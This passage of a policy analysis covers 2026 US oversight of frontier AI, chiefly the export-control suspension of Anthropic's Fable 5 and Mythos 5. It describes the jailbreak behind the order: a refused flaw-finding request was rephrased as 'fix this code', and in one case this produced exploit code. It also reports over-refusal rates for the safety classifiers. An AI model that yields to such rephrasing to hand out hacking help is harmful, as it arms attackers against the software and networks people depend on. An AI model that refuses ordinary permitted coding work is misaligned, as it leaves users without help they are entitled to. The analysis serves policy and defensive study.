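A better sign came in September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from British testers until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If the official was right, US agencies were by then reviewing new models from both companies. They may have used the NSA's benchmark, CAISI's older agreements or both.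 No company appears to have announced submitting a model under the August framework.

The NSA has tried voluntary review before. In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing work on cryptography that the agency feared would help foreign governments protect their messages. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send such papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Some researchers sent in papers, but the practice faded as the field grew and people got used to publishing without asking. The review offered researchers few benefits, and they risked little by skipping it. AI developers have stronger reasons to cooperate, because the NSA is a potential customer and other agencies can restrict their sales. Their participation may therefore last longer, but these pressures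 will also make it less clearly voluntary.

### The dispute over secret results

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. Some of their colleagues were upset, according to the version of the report in the Hindustan Times. They thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and that Cairncross was taking too much control. OpenAI had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

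On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and wanted the two bodies to work together. He argued that published findings help other researchers improve their own tests, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American developers about security weaknesses in its models.

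DeepSeek is a good example for Budd's case because the United States loses little by publicising the weaknesses of a Chinese model. A detailed report on an American model could help people attack the companies and agencies that use it. That risk justifies leaving some details out of CAISI's reports, but not ending their publication. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. CAISI had not resumed them by November.

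The case for a classified benchmark is stronger. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that an adversary who could study the test might work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data. The model may then solve them from memory, in which case its score no longer shows how well it would hack an unfamiliar system.

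Hickok nevertheless opposes the arrangement because so few people can check it. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure may never learn how a model scored, and neither may its developers if they lack security clearances. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the NSA treats two similar models alike. Ropes & Gray add that a foreign developer could face objections at home if it gave its model to an American spy agency for a secret evaluation.

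Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Adding another assessor would take time, which matters more now that the government has at most 30 days, but it would provide a check on the NSA without exposing the test questions.

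The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The argument for secrecy hardly applies to these criteria, because a hacker would learn little from, for example, a rule that partners must run critical infrastructure and protect their accounts well. Being chosen could be worth a great deal of money to a company. If a bank gets a powerful model months before its competitors, it can find and fix its own flaws first. The law firm A&O Shearman has already urged companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances, according to Just Security. Without published criteria, a rejected company can't tell whether its security was inadequate or a competitor had better connections.

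## The June 2026 export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, while the agencies were still designing the voluntary framework, the Commerce Department forbade foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models without a licence. The company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and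 none of them found a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower jailbreak, which got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The government learned of the jailbreak on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

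On Friday 12 June, officials demanded that Anthropic take the models down. At 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. By about 10 pm, Anthropic had disabled both worldwide.

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. David Sacks, who still advised the president, publicly gave the administration's version the next day, and Tom's Hardware reported it. Most other details come from unnamed people quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

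| Point in dispute | Administration's account | Account of Anthropic or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The release itself | Anthropic failed to "honor" the new executive order | The government explicitly approved it |
| First contact on 12 June | Officials spent hours early that day asking Anthropic to pull the model | A call came at 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline |
| Reaching Dario Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
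| Response to the jailbreak | Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model | The company had no details and never refused to fix anything |

The accounts of the refusal may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic could have been willing to fix the flaw but unwilling to take down its newest product in 90 minutes, and officials could have taken that as a refusal. The company did let the deadline pass, since the models were still running when the letter arrived almost three hours later. Officials may have given no details on the phone, but Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so Anthropic's staff could probably guess what the call was about.

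The complaint about the executive order is weak because President Trump had signed it only a week before the release, and the voluntary early-access process did not exist yet, so Anthropic had no procedure to follow. Fox Business' sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case, but nobody has published what officials expected the company to do. Anthropic's claim of explicit approval is also hard to check. One person close to the company told Axios only that the government knew about the launch and did not object, which is less than approval.

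### Eighteen days under the order

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the talks resumed, with Amodei mostly in the background and his co-founder Tom Brown meeting Lutnick.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. He let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first.

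Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added a new safeguard and made several commitments to the government. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, after almost 19 days. It had been available for three days before the order.

### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover software and technical information as well as physical goods, so a company can break them by emailing a design abroad.

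The bureau can impose a new licence requirement through a public rule, which usually takes months, or by privately notifying one company in an is-informed letter that a certain kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect when the letter arrives. Commerce has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world, which Just Security called unprecedented.

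Lutnick's stated reason was narrower than his order. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. The regulation he cited, section 744.22, covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. He also cited a part of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

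The order applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company in Ohio shows a Canadian engineer the design of a controlled engine part, the law treats that as an export to Canada, because she can take the knowledge home. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents. Lutnick applied the same idea to Anthropic's models, so letting the engineer use Fable 5 in Ohio counted as sending it to Canada.

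To comply, Anthropic needed to know its users' nationality as well as their location. A network address may show that a student is in Boston, but not whether the student is German or American. Many people reach Anthropic's models through other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig warned business customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the order could also cover such indirect use by their foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

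Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did make the order's burden visible to American customers. But the legal danger is enough to explain what Anthropic did that night.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export law applies most clearly to things that leave the country, but Fable 5 stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

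The model's weights are the billions of numbers that make it work. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so weights are the easiest of the three to treat as technology. Ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers.

The model's answers do reach users. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so detailed instructions for building a controlled cyberweapon might qualify, but a summary of a novel would not. Lutnick could have tried to restrict the dangerous answers, but his letter named the two models.

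The order stopped access to the running model, which is the hardest of the three to call an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the source code.

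The government's best reply is that repeated access to a model can transfer some of its technology through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this with its models. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because distillation seems much more practical at scale. Still, since distillation takes a great many questions, it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on a foreigner asking a single question.

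In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. The vote suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover remote use, but it doesn't prove that Commerce lacked the power to restrict it, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, went further and wrote that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. If he was right, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public to obey an order that did not cover most of its users. But a company can hardly act on that reading when its employees could be prosecuted if a court disagrees.

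A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. Without a ruling, the government could use the same legal theory to restrict the next model. The objections to the theory look stronger than the arguments for it, but courts often defer to the executive on national security.

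### The free-speech objection

The government has used export licences to restrict software before. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption much like a weapon and required a licence before people could publish encryption programs where foreigners might get them. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish one and sued. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, partly because officials could refuse a licence without clear standards or prompt court review. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. In 2000 another appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects source code.

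But in 1996 a federal judge in Washington rejected a similar challenge by Philip Karn, an engineer. The government had allowed him to export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code.

These rulings help Anthropic less than they might seem to, because Bernstein wanted other people to read his code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret. A claim based on the model's answers would be stronger, because they are mostly text that people read, and Americans lost access to them along with foreigners. The government could reply that it was regulating a hacking tool and had no interest in the ideas in its answers, and that the order did not bar Americans from using the model.

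The 1999 panel's worry about licensing without standards applies better to the 2026 order. Lutnick set no criteria that a foreign user or Anthropic could meet to get a licence. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", mainly because Congress and the bureau never designed these powers for AI systems that people use over the internet.

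### Standards, notice and appeal

An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and that no other company's model had reached that level. Officials did not publish this standard or explain how they measured it, so a developer with a model that was nearly as good at hacking could not know whether it had reached that level.

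On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick to fill these gaps. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked who had tested the models, whether other models could do the same things and whether the department had judged them all the same way. They also asked who could restore access and on what criteria, and whether the department had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that the Act requires when Commerce identifies an emerging technology to control.

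Anthropic had less than a day's warning of the binding order, even if officials had been calling since early morning. If the company's account is right, it had less than four and a half hours after the first call, and the letter contained no specific evidence about the jailbreak.

A company in this position also has few ways to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. The company can still argue in court that an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution, but that can easily take longer than 18 days. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter ending the controls set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

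### The government's case

The order is easier to defend as an emergency measure. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless describes a sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because officials can stop the export first and settle the technical argument afterwards. If they had waited a week and the jailbreak had been serious, criminals could have spent that week attacking hospitals and banks with a model as capable as Mythos. Acting on a minor jailbreak would be an expensive mistake, but one the government could reverse, since customers would lose a new product for a few weeks and go back to an older one.

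Anthropic had also supplied part of the argument by deciding that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for the public. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose the kind of risk that would lead a government to step in if it came from another technology.

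Officials used existing powers that Friday. Congress had passed the Act eight years earlier, export controls had long covered software and information, and Commerce already used is-informed letters. Sacks said that officials issued the order reluctantly, after asking Anthropic to act, and wanted to lift it once the company had patched the jailbreak. They did lift it after Anthropic blocked the technique. That counts against the idea that the order was simply another punishment for the company that had fought the Pentagon, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

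Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that powerful models need regulation and that good rules are very hard to write. But he thought such drastic controls were warranted only against an actively hostile company. Otherwise, he said, the government and the company should fix the problem together as fast as they can.

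The emergency argument supports a short suspension of Fable 5, but it doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Only vetted partners had access to Mythos 5, and they didn't need a jailbreak because Anthropic had already removed many of the model's safeguards for them.

Officials gave other reasons that fit Mythos 5 better. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. But a few weeks earlier, officials had complained about a foreign telecommunications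 company in Project Glasswing that they thought had Chinese ties, and Anthropic had cut off its access.

Each reason calls for a different remedy. A better classifier fixes a jailbreak, stricter vetting keeps out a suspect partner, and strengthening the government's networks takes time and work. Anthropic could not tell from Lutnick's letter which concern it had to address. The early return of Mythos 5 to approved users suggests that the jailbreak was only part of officials' concern, and that they also cared a good deal about who had the model.

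### What Anthropic had asked for

In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had called for such a power in an essay, saying it should be based on third-party assessments and protected against political favouritism.

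The June order was based on a statute but otherwise had little in common with this proposal. It applied to only one company, and Lutnick sent the letter in secret. The public read it only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Amazon's report was a kind of third-party assessment, but Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and a business partner, and nobody published the report before the government acted.

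Anthropic's proposal has a gap too, because it doesn't settle what should happen to a model while the assessors work. If Fable 5 had stayed online until an independent body reached a decision, the government would have had to accept the risk that worried it. Courts handle this problem with temporary restraining orders. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the other side can ask for a hearing within days. A similar rule for AI models would let officials act immediately and then require them to show their evidence. Anthropic would still have lost Fable 5 for a while, but it would have known what it had to disprove and when it would get a hearing.

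### Defenders, testers and staff without the model

The order interrupted work the government wanted done. Two people told Defense One that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. Some staff may have kept access to earlier versions under older arrangements.

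Lutnick's letter did not bar American citizens, and NSA employees must be citizens. The agency lost the model because Anthropic had switched it off for everyone. A copy on the NSA's own computers would probably have kept working. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the agency helped cause its own loss of access. If officials wanted Mythos 5 locked down until the government had hardened its networks, the order worked against that goal, because it took Mythos 5 away from the people who were using Mythos to find weaknesses in those networks.

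Project Glasswing's partners also lost access to Mythos 5. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so some could perhaps go back to the older model. The clearance of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to what Anthropic called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Foreign partners were still waiting when Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government over the others. The company evidently still wanted officials' agreement before it let foreign partners back in, even though the law no longer required it.

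The ban also covered allied governments. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff were foreign persons under the order and could no longer use the model, even to look for new jailbreaks. Gizmodo reported that Trump refused Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request to exempt Britain.

The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees who were not permanent residents from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's decision on 26 June to exempt the foreign employees for Mythos 5 suggests that Commerce came to agree.

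The order may also change what companies do when they find a flaw in someone else's model. Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw first and then mentioned it to officials, and a day later the product was no longer available. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". A partner that depends on a model now has a reason not to tell the government about its flaws, while a competitor has a reason to report them.

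## The jailbreak evidence and the terms for lifting the order

In his letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not say why he thought the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The main public explanation was the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. The government does not appear to have published the researchers' report or any analysis of it, so outsiders depend mostly on what Anthropic and one independent reviewer have said.

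### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, described the report in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, and she seems to have been the only outside expert who had read it at that point. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code containing planted flaws. They told Fable 5, Mythos and an older Anthropic model, Opus, to look for security problems in the code. Fable 5 declined, but it complied when the researchers changed the request to "fix this code". The researchers then worked by hand, in several steps, to turn the output into scripts that check whether the repairs work.

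A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. An attacker could therefore find weaknesses in someone else's software by asking a model to fix the code, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*.

Anthropic's account includes a more worrying case, in which Fable 5 wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but they may be describing the same thing, because a script that checks a repair may have to try the attack the repair should stop.

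Moussouris concluded that the researchers had made an ordinary defensive request and had not bypassed anything. She is well qualified to judge because she helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work in an international export-control agreement and sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her as its reviewer, and she already had strong views about export controls that hinder defenders.

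According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that officials saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have contributed to the order. If that is right, Anthropic had the report before Lutnick sent his letter. This would be hard to reconcile with the claim, made on the company's behalf, that it had no details of the jailbreak when officials called.

### The comparison with weaker models

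Anthropic tested other models and reported that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic listed for the single exploit demonstration could produce it: those three, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, which is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. An export control on Fable 5 could not keep this kind of help from a foreign attacker with access to any of these other models.

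Anthropic had an interest in the result, since its newest product was offline when it ran the tests, and it gave no success rates or numbers of attempts. However, Amazon and the government both had the report and could have repeated the comparison, and neither seems to have disputed it publicly. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, but they hadn't read the report, so their letter supports only the general claim that other models are good at finding flaws.

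The comparison is good evidence that Fable 5's answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about whether the same request could get Fable 5 to find flaws in harder code that only a Mythos-class model can find, because the test may have been easy enough that we would expect Haiku 4.5 to pass it. Some of the flaws were already public, so the models' training data may have included them, and the planted ones may have been simple.

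The government has offered assurances but no evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department, which reportedly had little to do with the order.

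Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had supposedly failed, which seems to favour Anthropic. But this is Anthropic's summary, written after weeks of negotiation, and CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments. Even very strong safeguards might be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model.

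### Why a harmless bypass can still matter

Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5 within days of its release, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. On this view, the danger was what others might later get out of the model.

Anthropic's comparison shows that the Fable 5 jailbreak gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, since GPT-5.5 can also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. But the safeguards still failed, and the comparison doesn't show that they would block a more dangerous request. It also makes sense to worry more about a failure in Fable 5 than in GPT-5.5, because Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 and its safeguards restrict access to Mythos-level hacking ability, which GPT-5.5 doesn't have.

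How much the bypass matters therefore depends on which flaws it works on. If "fix this code" works only for flaws that any model can find, it is a nuisance. If it also works for the hardest flaws, it gives the public some of what Anthropic had reserved for selected defenders. Someone could test this by asking Fable 5 to fix code containing a flaw that only Mythos-class models can find. Amazon's researchers apparently didn't do this. CAISI may have, but nobody has published a result.

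Anthropic's tests before the launch give some reason to think the most dangerous abilities were better protected. The company used an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns in a conversation and go back a step whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones. By this measure, Fable 5 was about ten times harder to misuse than Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout. But Opus 4.8 is much less useful to a skilled attacker, so attacks on Fable 5 could still cause more harm even if fewer succeed.

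The blogger Zvi concluded in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak at all. He still thought that officials should get some deference when they assert an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when they asked. That seems about right. The report raised a question that testers could probably have answered in days, so a short pause to answer it would have been reasonable. Unless officials had other evidence, the report was a poor reason to keep the model from the public for more than two weeks.

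### The safety margin and the new classifier

Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique had only got into Fable 5's "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and harmful requests usually score above 60. If the company blocks only requests that score above 60, it could miss a cleverly disguised request for ransomware that scores 50. Blocking everything above 30 adds a margin for such mistakes and catches the disguised request, but it also blocks many harmless requests that score between 30 and 60.

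The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can do. If a certain wording lowered any request's score by 10 points, a harmless request for a code review that scored 35 would score 25 and get through, but an open request for ransomware that scored 80 would still score 70 and be blocked. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any of its earlier models, so it expected many minor jailbreaks that didn't unlock anything dangerous.

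Most of Amazon's finding fits this explanation. Anthropic later published the categories its classifiers use, and it counts finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk. The exploit demonstration fits less well. It probably did no harm, since Haiku 4.5 could write it too, but in the same document Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 is supposed to block.

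David Sacks had said the dispute was easy to resolve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Moussouris thought nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Both were partly right. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

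The 99% figure covers the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier would stop a new one. Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that could find the same flaws, so a person who repeats Amazon's request may still get those flaws from Opus. The new classifier can stop people from using the request to exploit Fable 5's greater ability, but that has almost no value unless the technique would have worked on harder flaws.

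Anthropic said that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how many more. At launch, roughly 5% of ordinary queries triggered Fable 5's safeguards across all subjects, according to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If those blocks were random, someone who sent 20 requests would have a 64% chance of hitting at least one. An increase to 6% would raise that chance to 71%. In practice the blocks probably cluster by type of work, so someone who repairs login systems might see them often, while someone who builds web pages might rarely see one.

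In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that this harms the organisations that most need help, because few of them will ever qualify for Mythos. She also thought every American developer now had a reason to make its safeguards oversensitive so that the government wouldn't single it out. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

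Anthropic soon relaxed the restriction that Amazon's researchers had got around. On 1 September, two months after Fable 5's return, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, announced that all users could use it to look for flaws in source code. Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5. Anthropic gave it a wide safety margin for other requests, but reported that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked fewer of them than Fable 5 had at launch. The company evidently did not think ordinary flaw-finding was dangerous. The new classifier looks at least partly like a concession to get Fable 5 back on sale.

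### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, which is part of Lutnick's department, published a proof in June that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. If any bypass justified an export control, no capable model could stay on the market, so companies and officials need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

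On 30 June Anthropic proposed judging jailbreaks by four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Within days it published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Reviewers score a jailbreak on each criterion and add the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

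The criteria are:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score is 4, for output at the level of an expert or that greatly speeds up experts' work. If the score is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
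- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little work and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept secret gets 0.

For example, Anthropic rated a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards for many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a database attack found in common tutorials as CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a score for Amazon's finding, but the public facts allow a rough estimate.

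| Criterion | Reasons for a low score | Reasons for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit | Nobody has published a test of the technique on harder flaws |
| Breadth | It helped to find flaws, which is only one stage of an attack | It worked on several flaws, and the request suits almost any code |
| Ease of weaponisation | The researchers needed several manual steps to produce scripts | The request is three words long and takes no skill |
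| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately | A programmer could type it by accident, and Moussouris published it on 15 June |

The finding's level depends mostly on its score for capability gain. A judge who accepts Anthropic's comparison would score capability gain 0, which makes the finding CJS-0 whatever its other scores. That is probably the right result for the output in the report. But a judge who suspects that the technique would give even a small advantage on harder code might score it 1, and then breadth, ease and discoverability would count too. Those three scores could all be fairly high, so a one-point disagreement over capability gain could raise the finding by more than one level.

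Judges can also raise the final level but not lower it. They may raise it if, for example, the company has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, according to the draft. Moussouris defended Fable 5 by arguing that this behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed, but under the draft her argument would count towards a more severe rating.

The scale also doesn't capture the officials' worry well. It measures what a jailbreak gives an attacker now, compared with other tools, and not how badly the safeguards failed. A jailbreak's score therefore depends on when it happens. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have scored high, but one that revealed it today would score 0, because any scanner can find it. This rule is sensible for a single flaw, but as every company's models get better at hacking,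 it will lower the score of each jailbreak even while attackers become more dangerous overall.

*Jailbreak Evaluation*, an older scoring system from 0DIN, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and bases 40% of the score on how many developers and models a technique affects. A technique that defeated the safeguards of all eight models in Anthropic's comparison would therefore score higher on 0DIN's scale, while Anthropic's scale gives a lower score when other models have the same ability. Some of the eight may have had no safeguard against the request for the technique to defeat. Even so, 0DIN's system measures how widespread a problem is, while Anthropic's measures how much one model adds to it.

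### What the scoring of software flaws suggests

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, so its record is a useful guide to what a jailbreak scale can do.

CVSS gave software makers, customers and regulators a common way to rate the severity of flaws, but it turned out to be a poor guide to which ones to fix first. Attackers may ignore a flaw with a high score and use a lower-scoring one to break into thousands of networks. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision method that takes more account of circumstances. Another system, EPSS, uses data on real attacks to estimate the chance that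 someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

Nobody seems to have comparable data for jailbreaks, so judges have to estimate ease and discoverability. The scale also leaves out where the model is running. A jailbreak gets the same rating whether it works on a shop's chatbot or on an agent that controls a company's servers, though it could do far more damage in the second case.

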